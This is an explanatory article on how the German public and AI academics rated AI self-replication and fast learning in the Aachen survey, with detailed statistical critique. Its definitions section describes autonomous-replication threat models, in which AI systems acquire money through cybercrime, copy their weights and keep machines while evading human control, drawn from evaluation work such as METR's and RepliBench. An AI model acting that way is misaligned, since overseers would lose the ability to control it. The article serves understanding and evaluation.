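# What the public and experts think about AI that copies itself or learns faster than people

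## What "copying itself" and "learning faster than people" can mean

Surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly cover its effects on daily life, such as jobs, privacy and medicine. A few also cover whether AI systems will copy themselves or learn faster than people, and whether that would be useful or dangerous. Both ideas are older than the surveys. Mathematicians worked on machines that reproduce in the 1940s, and the classic argument about machines that design ever better machines dates from the 1960s. The survey answers can show how people imagine the growth of AI, if it is clear what they took the words to mean.

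Brauner, Glawe and colleagues ran a survey at RWTH Aachen University in 2023 ("the Aachen survey"), in which 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts rated short statements about AI in ten years' time. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025) reports the results, and the peer-reviewed version is titled *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026). The public thought it likely that AI "learns faster than humans" and rather likely that it "can recreate itself". They rated both as likelier than the academics did, which is somewhat surprising because the academics expected more of AI than the public across all 71 statements taken together.

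The public may overrate the technology, or the public and the experts may have rated different things. Both statements are only a few words long, and each is plainly true on some readings and doubtful on others. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not capture the motives behind the ratings, and nobody knows which reading a given respondent had in mind.

### Kinds of copying

A chatbot consists mostly of a very large file of numbers produced by training, called weights, plus some ordinary programs that run it. Copying the file is as simple as making a backup, and little changes if a program gives the command instead of a person. A respondent who thinks of copying this way will agree that software can copy itself, and may see little point in the question.

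Self-replication, in the sense that matters for AI, means that a system makes a working copy of itself, rather than just an inactive file on a disk, with or without human help. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for language models, uses a somewhat stricter definition. The model has to make a copy that functions and runs, without human intervention, and the copying has to persist and work across different computing environments. Ordinary software already meets the basic definition. For example, a busy web server starts extra running copies of the same program when more visitors arrive. *From Text to Life* (2024), a paper on language models and artificial life, gives computer viruses as an example of artificial systems that copy themselves, and describes AI agents that start "siblings" to divide up a task as an early form of the same thing. The paper also uses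 the word more loosely for the spread of a system's outputs, as when people pass on a joke that a chatbot wrote, though probably few respondents have that meaning in mind.

Autonomous replication is much harder, because the system must also obtain, without human help, the computers and money that the copy needs. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes what this would require. The system would have to make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and spend it on computing power. It would have to install its weights and supporting programs on new machines and improve that software. It would also have to notice when a strategy fails and try another. A computer worm does part of this, since it takes over other people's machines without a human operator. But a worm is small enough to run almost anywhere,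 doesn't need money, and usually has only the methods its author gave it.

Researchers who test for autonomous replication define it differently. The UK AI Security Institute's test suite, *RepliBench*, divides the ability into four parts: obtaining the model's own weights, running them on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping access to the machines while evading human control. Kinniment and colleagues at the research group METR deliberately left out obtaining the weights, because a thief or a leak could supply them and the group wanted a threshold that would still be useful in that case. A system that could do everything except get its own weights out of a guarded data centre would therefore count as capable of autonomous replication under METR's definition but not under the Institute's.

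Finally, a system could build a successor by designing or training a different system, perhaps a more able one. This is self-improvement rather than copying. Self-improvement means an AI system raising its own abilities or building a more able successor. Programmers routinely do something similar with ordinary software when they use a compiler, the program that translates their code into machine instructions, to build the compiler's next release, but they write the improvements themselves. The Aachen survey had a separate statement for improvement, "can optimize itself", but respondents could easily have read "recreate" as building a successor, since it can mean making something anew as well as duplicating it. The public answered in German and the experts in English, so the word may not have meant quite the same thing to both groups.

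### Kinds of fast learning

"Learns faster than humans" is also unclear. The most obvious reading is that it takes less time. The standard example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other board games by playing against itself. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), describes it as learning much faster than human champions. The same book lists the number of samples that such methods need for every new task as one of two big obstacles to general intelligence. Programs of this type play more games in training than a human champion could play in a lifetime. Someone who knows all this could correctly answer that AlphaZero learned in less time than people do but needed far more games.

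Sample efficiency measures how few games, examples or attempts a learner needs to reach a given skill. Whether AI learns faster than people by this measure depends heavily on the system. *Language and Experience* (2025) reports one experiment in which people and three kinds of AI played ten unfamiliar games with a limit of ten lives. The median participant solved nine of the ten games. The researchers' own program, which works out explicit theories of how each game behaves, solved all ten. A standard deep reinforcement learning program did not complete a single level, and agents that relied on a language model alone never solved more than one level per game.

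The evidence on learning from demonstrations is similarly mixed. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) describes people as learning what they need from a few videos, often from a single good one, while the AI agent kept improving with each added video. But the human learners were the paper's own authors, and they took the test only after watching 12 or more videos, so the remark about a single video is more an impression than a measurement. In robotics, *HOST* (2026) treats time and data as separate quantities. A robot learned a new manual skill from one video of a person in about 29 seconds on average. The fastest conventional method took four hours, mostly for collecting 50 demonstrations by remote control and for further training, so the robot saved both time and examples. However, this compares robots with other robots, and a person can also often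 copy a movement after seeing it once.

Whether an AI learns faster than people also depends on whether one counts its initial training. A language model can pick up an invented word from one sentence, but it has already been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

Some respondents may think of the pace at which companies replace one model with a better one, rather than how fast a single system learns. If this year's model passes an exam that last year's failed, AI could be said to have learned a lot in a year, even though engineers trained a new model and the old one has not improved. A respondent can find this pace astonishing and still believe that any particular model learns slowly.

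Or they may think of sharing. One person learning to drive doesn't teach anyone else to drive. But when a manufacturer trains one delivery robot to open a new type of gate, it can send the changed weights overnight to every other robot of the same design, and those robots need only the download to learn the skill. Even if a robot needed more practice than a child does, robots as a group could still learn faster than children.

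Two people who agree on every fact about AI could therefore give opposite ratings to the same statement. This might explain part of the gap between academics and everyone else in the Aachen result. Academics who work with training methods that need a lot of data may think of how many examples AI needs and hesitate, while everyone else thinks of how long it takes to learn. This is a guess, and the ratings alone are not enough to test it.

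### Where the two ideas come from

The mathematician John von Neumann lectured on the theory of self-copying machines in the late 1940s, and Arthur Burks completed von Neumann's book on it, *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, after his death. Von Neumann observed that a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes. A machine that builds another machine apparently has to contain a full description of it plus the rules for building it, so one would expect each generation to be simpler than the last. Yet he also observed that living things reproduce and have become more complicated over the ages.

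To resolve this, he imagined a machine floating in a container with an unlimited supply of simple parts, of about a dozen kinds, which it can pick up and join together. The machine combines a constructor, which builds whatever an instruction describes, with a copier, which duplicates instructions. If the instruction describes the constructor and the copier, the constructor builds a second pair and the copier makes a second instruction to go with it. Together these form a complete machine that can repeat the process. The original machine uses the description twice, once as a recipe to follow and once as text to copy.

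From this von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical size can build only machines simpler than themselves. Above that size, the process "can become explosive", with each machine producing others more complex and more capable than itself. He guessed that the critical number of parts was in the millions but admitted he had no good estimate. His idea of machines that copy themselves already included self-improvement. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such designs, he wanted machines that could do other useful work besides reproducing and whose work could grow more complex as they evolved.

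He was less impressed by computers' speed. He estimated that each component of the computers of his day was about 5,000 times faster than a neuron, but that the human nervous system had a million times as many components, so it could do roughly 200 times as much in the same time.

The other source is a short argument by the statistician I. J. Good in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. He favoured building an ultraintelligent machine, and the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early. He wrote that it would be the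 last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, notes that many people have since questioned the argument.

### Why people connect them with runaway growth

Copying can lead to rapid growth because copies can make copies. If every copy makes one more in each round, a single system becomes 1,024 after ten rounds and over a million after twenty. This growth continues only while each new copy has a computer to run on, and a copy that is stored but not running has no effect on the outside world. That is why the definitions of autonomous replication emphasize money and computers.

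With self-improvement, ability compounds. If a machine redesigns itself and gains 10 percent in every round, after a hundred rounds it is almost 14,000 times as able as at the start, whatever that would mean in practice. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the machine never gets more than about 21 percent above its starting point. Good's step from "could design better machines" to an explosion needs something like the first case, but his definition of the machine does not settle which case holds. Fast learning could shorten the rounds, but that depends on what the machine learns quickly, since a program that masters chess in an afternoon does not get better at designing programs by doing so.

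Kinniment and colleagues consider the two processes together. In their scenario, thousands or millions of copies outside human control could spend money on making more copies, speed themselves up, retrain themselves and possibly train more advanced successors. Their main point is that once a system can do all this, it becomes very hard to set an upper limit on what it might accomplish. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) similarly describes self-replication as a standard part of threat models, the step-by-step accounts of how AI agents could come to do serious harm. A specialist who has read this literature may think of all this on hearing that an AI "can recreate itself", while someone else may think only of a system making a backup.

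### Who "the public" and "the experts" are

In surveys of this kind, "the public" means adults in one country, usually people who have signed up with a survey panel company. The 1,100 people in the Aachen survey were between 18 and 85 years old, with a median age of 51, and received about one euro each. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, 2024) calls them a representative sample. The later paper describes the sample more cautiously, as approximating the German population in age, gender, social status and region.

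The Aachen survey used the term "expert" loosely. The survey team invited about 450 AI researchers, found through their own networks and recent publications, and asked them to pass the invitation on. The team kept respondents who had worked in the field for more than a year and rated their own knowledge of AI as at least basic. Of the 119 who remained, 57 described themselves as experts or recognized authorities, while slightly more than half described themselves only as well-informed (51) or as having basic knowledge (11). The group had a median of five years of experience and five publications, and 77 of the 119 came from Germany.

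They also differed from the public in age and sex. Their median age was 36.5, and 93 of them were men, compared with 524 of the 1,100 people in the public sample. Some of the gap between the two groups could reflect differences between younger men and everyone else.

Surveying different experts could produce a different gap. A researcher who works on medical images knows a lot about how many examples a model needs but may know nothing about whether an AI agent could rent a server under a false name, which is a question for a security engineer. Staff at AI companies see systems before the public does, but their pay depends on the success of those systems. Brauner and colleagues warn against reading much into the absolute likelihood ratings of either group, because specialists tend to forecast only slightly better than laypeople. For a question about the next ten years, the most useful expert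 might be someone with a record of accurate forecasts, even if they have never published on AI.

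## How the main survey asked its questions

The Aachen survey follows what psychologists call the psychometric approach, which was never meant to produce forecasts. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues started it in 1978 with *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, a study in which people rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power.

Brauner contrasts two ways of thinking about risk. In one, risk depends on how probable each bad event is and how much harm it would do, so a researcher needs good estimates of both. In the other, the researcher asks people to rate the threat they perceive on a scale and doesn't look for an objective probability. Someone who rates nuclear power as riskier than smoking may be wrong about the number of deaths, but the rating is still a good record of how risky nuclear power seems to them.

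According to *Mapping acceptance* (Brauner, 2024), Slovic also found two dimensions behind such ratings: dread, and how unknown a risk seems. He used these to place hazards on a map. Other researchers have since applied the approach to gene technology, genetically modified food and carbon capture.

The method suits AI in one respect, since there are no agreed figures for how probable or harmful most AI scenarios are. But people in 1978 knew what a bicycle was, and researchers could compare the ratings with accident statistics. People have no such clear idea of what "AI can recreate itself" means, and there are no statistics to compare their ratings with. The Aachen team also asked about likelihood, a question with a right answer that should be known by 2033 if people can agree on what the statement means. They collected these answers like all the others, as impressions on a short scale.

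### Choosing the statements

The team developed the 71 statements from expert workshops and earlier research, including *What does the public think about artificial intelligence?* (2023), a survey by Brauner, Hick and colleagues of a younger convenience sample (people who were easy to reach). To cover society broadly, they included statements on each of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's six subsystems of modern society: economy, law, science, politics, religion and education. They also removed duplicates and tightened the wording over several rounds.

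This is a reasonable way to cover different areas of life, but it is less helpful for statements about the abilities of AI itself. "Can recreate itself" and "learns faster than humans" don't belong to any one of the six subsystems, and the list mixes them with statements about bank loans, loneliness and warfare.

The mix of statements affects the overall averages. Brauner concedes that the public's negative mood across the whole list may partly reflect how many statements are plainly unpleasant, such as "is misused by criminals". He also warns that a skewed selection could create correlations that would not appear in a better one. Ratings of a single statement are less affected, though a respondent who has just read "destroys humanity" may be in a darker mood when rating the next one.

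### What each respondent did

Each respondent rated 15 statements, drawn at random from the 71, on five scales. Every statement completed the phrase "In 10 years, AI…". Each scale had six boxes between two opposite descriptions.

| Rating | What it covers | Ends of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Expected likelihood | Whether the development will occur within ten years | will not happen – will happen |
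| Personal risk | The risk to the respondent | low risk – high risk |
| Social risk | The risk to society as a whole | socially harmless – socially harmful |
| Benefit | How useful the development is | useless – useful |
| Attributed value | Whether it would be good or bad if it came true | negative – positive |

Only the value question included an explicit instruction to assume that the development comes true. The risk questions did not include one, at least in the English wording. Someone who thinks AI will never recreate itself could therefore rate the risk as low for that reason, or as high because they think it would be terrible if it happened.

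The likelihood question has a similar gap. If respondents believed in 2023 that AI already learned faster than people, they could only tick "will happen", the same answer as someone who expected this to take nine years.

In the public sample, the two risk ratings had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. Because the ratings were almost interchangeable, the preprints left social risk out of the analysis.

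Giving each person a random selection of statements keeps a survey short, but it also means fewer people rate each statement. In the Aachen survey, each person rated 15 of the 71 statements, so each statement had on average about 232 raters from the public and only about 25 from the expert group. *The German Artificial Intelligence Experience and Attitude Survey (AIEAS)* (Gnambs, Griese and Zinn, 2026) presents a questionnaire for large household panels that similarly gives each person only some of a set of short descriptions of AI applications.

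Each statement received only about 25 expert ratings. The likelihood ratings in both groups have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average) of about 67 points on the survey's range from -100 to +100. If the spread for a single statement is similar, the margin of error is about plus or minus 26 points for the experts' average and 9 for the public's. The true margins are probably somewhat smaller, because the figure of 67 also includes differences between statements. Even so, a 20-point gap between the groups on one statement could easily be due to chance. The averages across all 71 statements are much more precise, because they use 1,785 expert ratings and 16,500 public ones for each scale.

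The random draw also means that few people rated both statements that matter here. The chance of getting both was about 4 percent, which works out to roughly 46 members of the public and 5 experts. That is too few to show reliably whether the people who expect AI to learn fast also expect it to recreate itself.

### From a tick to a percentage

The papers report averages on a range from -100% to +100%. With six evenly spaced boxes, numbered 1 to 6, the middle of the scale is 3.5 and each end is 2.5 away from it. The conversion is then

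score = (box − 3.5) ÷ 2.5 × 100

For someone who ticks the fifth box, this gives 1.5 ÷ 2.5 × 100, or +60. The scores for the six boxes, in order, are -100, -60, -20, +20, +60 and +100.

If five people rate how likely a statement is and tick boxes 6, 5, 5, 4 and 2, their scores are +100, +60, +60, +20 and -60, which average +36. Converting the average box number, 4.4, to a score gives the same result.

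The percent sign makes these figures easy to misread. A likelihood score of +60 means that the average answer was the fifth box out of six, not that people see a 60 percent chance. Zero on this scale is the midpoint between "will not happen" and "will happen", whereas a probability of zero means that something is impossible. Nor is it justified to convert the scores to probabilities by treating -100 as 0 percent and +100 as 100 percent, which would turn +60 into 80 percent. Nobody told respondents what probability each box stood for, so two people who both think something has a 70 percent chance might tick different boxes.

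An average can also hide disagreement. The score is +60 if everyone ticks the fifth box, but it is also +60 if 80 percent of people tick "will happen" and 20 percent tick "will not happen". The team published its raw data, so other researchers can check how the answers behind a given average were distributed.

The lack of a neutral option matters most for scores near the middle. Brauner and colleagues chose an even number of boxes to encourage decisive answers, which makes sense if people have an opinion but are reluctant to give it. Someone who has never thought about AI recreating itself has no opinion, and any box they tick makes them look as if they lean one way. If all respondents ticked the box just above the middle, the score would be +20, close to the public's likelihood score for "can recreate itself". A mixture of firm believers and firm sceptics could produce the same score.

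### Who answered, and whose answers counted

Both groups took the survey in 2023. ChatGPT had come out at the end of 2022, so they were rating the future of a technology that most people had only just encountered. The peer-reviewed version of the results, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in the journal *AI & Society* more than two years later, in April 2026.

The panel company recruited 1,354 members of the public, and the team excluded 254 of them, or about 19 percent. To be included, a person had to finish the survey, follow an instruction to tick "rather agree" (a check that they were reading), and take at least about 3.3 minutes, a third of the 9.8-minute median.

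Matching a survey sample to a population on a few characteristics, such as age and region, doesn't guarantee good measurements for everyone in that population. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a preprint by Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, reviews 44 papers with public surveys about AI and gives an example from public health. One set of results put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1 percent and another at 6 percent, but results for the European majority showed no such discrepancy. If surveys can differ that much on whether people smoke, they can presumably also differ on what people make of a phrase about AI.

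In the expert group, 139 people got past the survey's first page. The team excluded 20 of them for having too little experience or knowledge of AI or for answering too fast. The invitation stressed that the study was of academic interest and promised open data, so academics who care about public attitudes to AI may be overrepresented.

Most of the experts lived in Germany, and the next largest group, from the Netherlands, had only 10 people, so we can learn little from the results about AI researchers elsewhere. However, differences between countries are less likely to explain any gap between the experts and the public than they would be if most of the experts had lived in the United States.

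### Does "recreate itself" mean copying?

The public took the survey in German, so they did not see the English words "can recreate itself", which Brauner uses in his list of their ratings. The experts did see the English wording, but English was probably a second language for most of them.

The English verb could be a translation of several German verbs. *Sich kopieren* or *sich vervielfältigen* would clearly mean that AI makes copies of itself. *Sich neu erschaffen* would be closer to creating itself anew, which could mean that it rebuilds itself in a different form. *Sich reproduzieren* could mean copying but might remind people of animals having young. Readers therefore can't tell from the English verb which idea the public was rating.

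In his slides on the method, *Micro scenarios for technology analysis*, Brauner (2025) shortens the statement to "self-recreation" and lists it separately from "self-optimization", so he evidently didn't regard it as another way of saying that AI improves itself. But "self-recreation" is as vague as the original, and respondents saw only the statement.

The public's answer is therefore weak evidence of what people think about self-replication. It is even weaker evidence of what they think about autonomous replication, because the statement doesn't mention computers or money. "Learns faster than humans" is easier to translate, but probably just as ambiguous in German as in English.

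The translation seems to have worked well enough overall. The two groups' likelihood ratings for the 71 statements correlate at 0.73, which would be very unlikely if the groups had in effect read different questionnaires. But a few statements could easily have changed meaning in translation, and a statement with an ambiguous verb is a likely candidate.

### The case for quick ratings, and the case against

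Researchers who study attitudes to a technology usually describe it in detail and ask several questions about each thing they want to measure. For copying, they might ask separately whether an AI could duplicate its own files, whether it could start the duplicate without help, and whether the duplicate could keep running. If someone read one question in an unusual way, their answers to the others would partly make up for it.

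Brauner acknowledges giving up this benefit so that researchers can cover many topics in one survey, quickly and cheaply, without asking respondents a string of nearly identical questions. He argues that the task is also easy because respondents only have to recall their attitude to each topic once and can then apply it to the same few scales. In his slides, he describes the result as a rough measurement of many scenarios that captures "affective technology evaluation", or how people feel about a technology.

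Brauner also has a good argument against the longer questionnaires. Research on a widely used model of technology acceptance has found that the wording of the questions can predict much of the pattern in the answers before anyone has answered, because similarly worded questions get similar answers. The slides sum this up as "We evaluate the menu and not the food." Brauner instead asks about a wide range of topics, rather than asking many similar questions.

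Short, unexplained statements work well for measuring a person's general attitude to AI. If someone rates 15 varied statements and finds nearly all of them risky, that probably reflects their general attitude, and misunderstanding one statement will hardly matter. The method works much less well for finding out what people think about a single statement, because they have only a few words to go on. If the German verb gave people the wrong idea, it did so for everyone who saw it, and adding more respondents would not remove the error.

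The argument that people only need to recall their attitude also assumes they have one. Most people probably have some attitude to AI making medical diagnoses, but many will have first met the idea of AI recreating itself in the survey. Participants also had to decide quickly, giving 75 ratings in about ten minutes. That left less than eight seconds per rating after the time for questions about themselves. Someone who took just over 3.3 minutes, long enough to stay in the sample, spent less than three seconds on each rating.

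In that time people can react to a phrase, but they can't think much about whether an AI system could rent a server. Brauner accepts that the ratings are quick judgments rather than thorough assessments, but he takes their strong, systematic patterns as a sign that the measurement is reliable. The patterns do show that people weren't ticking boxes at random, but they would also appear if people answered the questions about risk, benefit and value from one overall feeling (the affect heuristic). The near-perfect match between personal and social risk suggests that people didn't always treat the scales as separate questions.

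Across the 71 statements, the public's likelihood ratings had almost no correlation with its value ratings (0.05). People were willing to say that something unpleasant would happen, or that something pleasant would not, so their likelihood ratings can't have simply reflected whether they liked an idea.

Even so, a likelihood rating doesn't show what the person expected to happen. Brauner says each topic deserves deeper study, including qualitative work, to find out why people answer as they do. For the two statements about copying and learning, researchers could start by asking respondents after the ratings what they had pictured, which would take perhaps a minute.

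## How the public and AI academics rated the two scenarios

The public rated AI learning faster than humans as the third most likely of the 71 statements in the Aachen survey, behind AI driving cars and criminals misusing AI. It ranked 31st among the academics. Both groups were much less sure that AI would be able to recreate itself.

The table shows the average scores that Brauner and colleagues published for these two statements and some related ones. Each cell lists the public's score first and the academics' second.

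| "In 10 years, AI…" | Expected likelihood | Personal risk | Benefit | Attributed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| learns faster than humans | 60.5 / 42.0 | 34.6 / 8.6 | 21.6 / 44.4 | -3.6 / 16.0 |
| can recreate itself | 21.2 / 12.0 | 51.8 / 60.0 | -12.7 / 18.7 | -33.9 / -30.7 |
| can optimize itself | 45.0 / 58.0 | 43.0 / 30.4 | 11.6 / 58.0 | -9.5 / 29.0 |
| is more intelligent than humans | 17.6 / -5.9 | 49.0 / 15.7 | 4.8 / 11.8 | -22.3 / -3.9 |
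| is ahead of humans in its abilities | 29.5 / 25.0 | 43.3 / 9.7 | 10.2 / 45.8 | -14.6 / 24.6 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18.1 / -24.2 | 57.2 / 43.9 | -23.8 / -33.3 | -45.8 / -50.8 |
| destroys humanity | -19.8 / -76.0 | 42.3 / 30.7 | -29.4 / -76.0 | -43.4 / -80.8 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 47.0 / 79.0 | 20.9 / 4.9 | 32.3 / 54.3 | 16.0 / 60.5 |
| Average of all 71 statements | 12.7 / 25.2 | 34.7 / 19.3 | -5.2 / 15.3 | -19.7 / -4.0 |

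The team apparently scored the six boxes as -100, -67, -33, +33, +67 and +100, with a gap around zero where a neutral box would have been. With these scores, 27 answers can produce the academics' four averages for fast learning (42.0, 8.6, 44.4 and 16.0). Evenly spaced scores (-100, -60, -20, +20, +60 and +100) could not produce all four with any number of answers up to 40. The public's average of 60.5 for fast learning is therefore slightly below the score for the fifth box, and its 21.2 for "can recreate itself" is below the score for the fourth, the mildest "yes". The same arithmetic suggests that 25 academics rated "can recreate itself".

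The academics rated 50 of the 71 statements as more likely than the public did, and 54 as less of a personal risk. But the public rated both statements about learning and copying as more likely than the academics did, and the academics rated "can recreate itself" as a greater personal risk than the public did.

### Learning faster than humans

The public was fairly relaxed about AI that learns faster than people, compared with how it rated other statements. It gave this scenario a risk score of 34.6, almost exactly its average for all 71 statements, and rated only eight statements as more beneficial. Its overall value rating was close to neutral at -3.6, compared with an average of -19.7.

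The academics liked the idea more than the public did and saw hardly any danger in it for themselves. Their risk score of 8.6 was 26 points below the public's, the largest difference between the groups on this statement.

On average, both groups thought AI was more likely to learn faster than people than to become more intelligent than people. The public's likelihood score fell from 60.5 for learning faster to 17.6 for being more intelligent, and the academics' fell from 42.0 to -5.9. The scores for AI that people can no longer control were 18.1 for the public and -24.2 for the academics. Most respondents therefore probably thought of fast learning as another thing computers do quickly, like arithmetic, and not as the start of runaway growth.

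### Recreating itself

The public considered self-recreation risky (51.8) and rather useless (-12.7). The academics considered it at least as risky (60.0) but somewhat useful (18.7). The two groups still gave it nearly the same overall value (-33.9 for the public and -30.7 for the academics).

The academics gave only eight statements a higher risk score than "Can recreate itself". These were about criminals misusing AI, AI knowing everything about the respondent, warfare, automated news, control over the messages people receive, surveillance in private and in public, and favouring certain groups. Nearly all of those dangers depend on what people do with AI. Of the top nine statements, only "Can recreate itself" describes an ability of the system without mentioning a use.

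The academics also gave self-recreation a higher personal risk than "can no longer be controlled by humans" (43.9) and twice the risk of "destroys humanity" (30.7). These ratings make no sense if taken literally, because an AI that copies itself can hardly do anyone more harm than one that kills everybody. Presumably many academics rated the risk of extinction as low because they didn't expect it to happen. When rating value, they had to assume that it would, and they gave "destroys humanity" -80.8, compared with -30.7 for self-recreation. The value scores therefore better show how bad people thought each outcome would be.

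The academics gave "can recreate itself" a likelihood of only 12.0 and one of their highest risk scores. They would have rated someone duplicating a file as nearly certain and harmless, so at least some of them must have imagined something much more demanding, perhaps a system that sets up working copies of itself without help.

The academics don't seem to have read "can recreate itself" as another way of saying that AI improves itself. They gave "can optimize itself" 58.0 for likelihood, 46 points more than "can recreate itself", and rated its risk half as high and its benefit three times as high. The public's likelihood ratings for the two also differed, by 24 points. Respondents may still connect self-replication with self-improvement, as von Neumann did, but these averages don't show it. However, "optimize" is a mild word. Plenty of ordinary software optimizes itself in some sense, for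 example by adjusting its own settings, and academics who tune models would know that.

### General abilities and practical uses

The public expected more of AI than the academics did in some areas and less in others. It expected less in medical diagnosis, where its likelihood score was 47.0 against the academics' 79.0. The academics were also far more confident that AI would help people with their tasks (87.4 against 39.4), improve health (69.3 against 19.7) and teach students (66.7 against 24.0).

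Averaging a few statements of each kind gives a rough comparison of how likely people think it is that AI will have general abilities and practical uses. The general abilities in the table are learning faster than humans, recreating itself, optimizing itself, being more intelligent than humans and being ahead of them in abilities. The practical uses chosen for comparison are medical diagnosis, decisions on medical treatment, teaching, helping with tasks and keeping elderly people company. The public's average likelihood score was 34.8 for both groups. The academics' average was 26.2 for the general abilities and 69.2 for the practical uses.

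The result doesn't depend much on which practical uses are chosen. Adding self-driving cars, which the public was more confident about than the academics, and planes that fly themselves changes the averages for practical uses to 38 for the public and 64 for the academics.

The public thought an AI that outdoes people in general was about as likely as one that does a particular job in a clinic or classroom. This is odd, since a system more capable than humans could presumably also teach a class. The academics thought AI was much closer to doing these jobs than to outdoing people in general, which is the more natural order if progress comes one task at a time.

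The public had higher expectations than the academics mostly about what AI would be like. It gave much higher likelihood scores to AI having its own consciousness (-10.7 against the academics' -51.7), being omniscient (-14.6 against -55.2) and considering humans a threat (-11.6 against -46.7). The academics gave higher scores to AI having authority over political decisions, justice, hiring and firing, and loans (68.1 for loans, against the public's 35.7).

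Petrova (2026) reports in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* that, in the journal version of the study, the researchers grouped the 71 statements by how people had rated them and found two main clusters. One contained supportive systems, such as health monitors and city planning tools, which both groups generally approved of. The other contained autonomous and dominant systems that make political decisions or determine warfare, and the public was quicker to treat these as one category of severe threat. This fits the idea that people sort AI into helpers and rulers. But the academics considered AI in warfare and politics more likely than the public did, so the clusters don't fully match the difference in expectations.

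The public's average ratings were closer together than the academics', which ranged from -76.0 for "destroys humanity" to 90.5 for misuse by criminals. Brauner and colleagues interpret the academics' wider range as a sign that experts have more differentiated views. Guessing by the public could also explain the difference, because random answers pull every average towards the middle of the scale. If many members of the public were unsure and ticked almost anything, their score for an unlikely event would be too high and their score for a likely one too low. This could account for some of the public's apparent belief in conscious or murderous AI, and for some of its apparent doubts about medical diagnosis.

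Guessing can't explain the public's likelihood scores for the two main statements, though. It would have moved them toward the middle, but on both statements they were further from the middle than the academics' scores.

### How much of this could be chance

With only 27 and 25 academics behind these averages, a few different people could have changed them a lot. The usual measure of this is the standard error, which is roughly how far a result would typically move if one repeated the survey with new people. For the gap between two groups it is

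standard error = √(SD₁² ÷ n₁ + SD₂² ÷ n₂)

where SD is the standard deviation of the answers in each group and n is the number of people who answered. The published standard deviations for likelihood are 67.4 for the academics and 66.7 for the public, and each statement had on average about 232 raters from the public. For "learns faster than humans" this gives

√(67.4² ÷ 27 + 66.7² ÷ 232) ≈ 13.7

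The public's lead of 18.5 points is therefore about 1.4 standard errors. If the two groups had the same views, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in six. On "can recreate itself", the public's lead is 9.2 points with a standard error of 14.2, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. The survey doesn't establish that the public considers either development more likely than AI academics do.

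The strongest evidence of a real difference between the public and the academics is in the perceived benefit of self-recreation, where the gap is 31.4 points, or 2.4 times its standard error of about 13. The gap in perceived risk for fast learning is 2.0 standard errors. The other four gaps, in benefit and value for fast learning and in risk and value for self-recreation, are all below 2 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

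These standard errors are somewhat too large because the published standard deviations also include differences between statements. After a rough correction, the benefit gap is almost 2.9 standard errors, but both likelihood gaps are still below 2.

The number of comparisons is a larger problem. Even if the two groups agreed on how useful everything was, three or four of the 71 benefit gaps would exceed two standard errors by chance. Anyone searching the whole list for differences therefore needs a stricter threshold, about 3.4 standard errors. The benefit gap on self-recreation doesn't reach that threshold, but the likelihood gap on "destroys humanity" exceeds it, at 56 points or about four standard errors.

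Overall, the academics rated AI as more useful than the public did, by an average of 20.5 points. This general optimism explains most of their more favourable view of AI that recreates itself, and the remaining 11 points could easily be due to chance. So there is little sign that academics see a special use in this kind of AI.

The public's answers look more unusual when the same comparison is made for likelihood. The academics' scores were on average 12.5 points higher than the public's, but on fast learning they were 18.5 points lower. That is 31 points below the average difference, or about 2.2 standard errors. For self-recreation, the corresponding figure is 22 points, or about 1.5 standard errors. This is some evidence that the academics' scores exceed the public's by less than usual, or not at all, on fast learning, but it's unclear whether the academics really expected it less than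 the public did.

Averages over several statements are more reliable than single statements. Academics averaged 34 points higher than the public on the five practical uses, a gap of about five standard errors. The public averaged 8.5 points higher on the five general abilities, or 1.3 standard errors. So academics clearly expect more useful work from AI than the public does. It is much less certain that the public expects more general ability, except for the extreme statements about AI destroying humanity or escaping control.

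*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), a related survey, gave the same 71 statements to 52 people from Germany and 60 from China, most of them highly educated and recruited through personal networks. The average benefit score for "can recreate itself" was 23.8 in the German group and -16.7 in the Chinese group, but this gap is weak evidence of a cultural difference because so few people rated the statement. Judging by the decimals, only seven German and eight Chinese participants did, so one person moving from one end of the scale to the other would change the German average by 29 points. The paper advises caution about individual statements for this reason.

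### Why the two groups might differ

Brauner and colleagues suggest that experts see less risk because they are more familiar with AI, while the public may dwell on the downsides because of limited knowledge, uncertainty and negative media coverage. Their public sample gives this some support, since people who felt better prepared to deal with AI saw less risk in it (a correlation of -0.18) and more benefit (0.27). These correlations are weak, and they don't show that knowledge is the cause, since people who like AI may make more effort to learn about it.

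However, Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and others that found the opposite, with people who had more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT tending to see AI as riskier. Familiarity also doesn't explain the ratings of self-recreation well, because the people who knew most about AI were at least as worried about it as everyone else.

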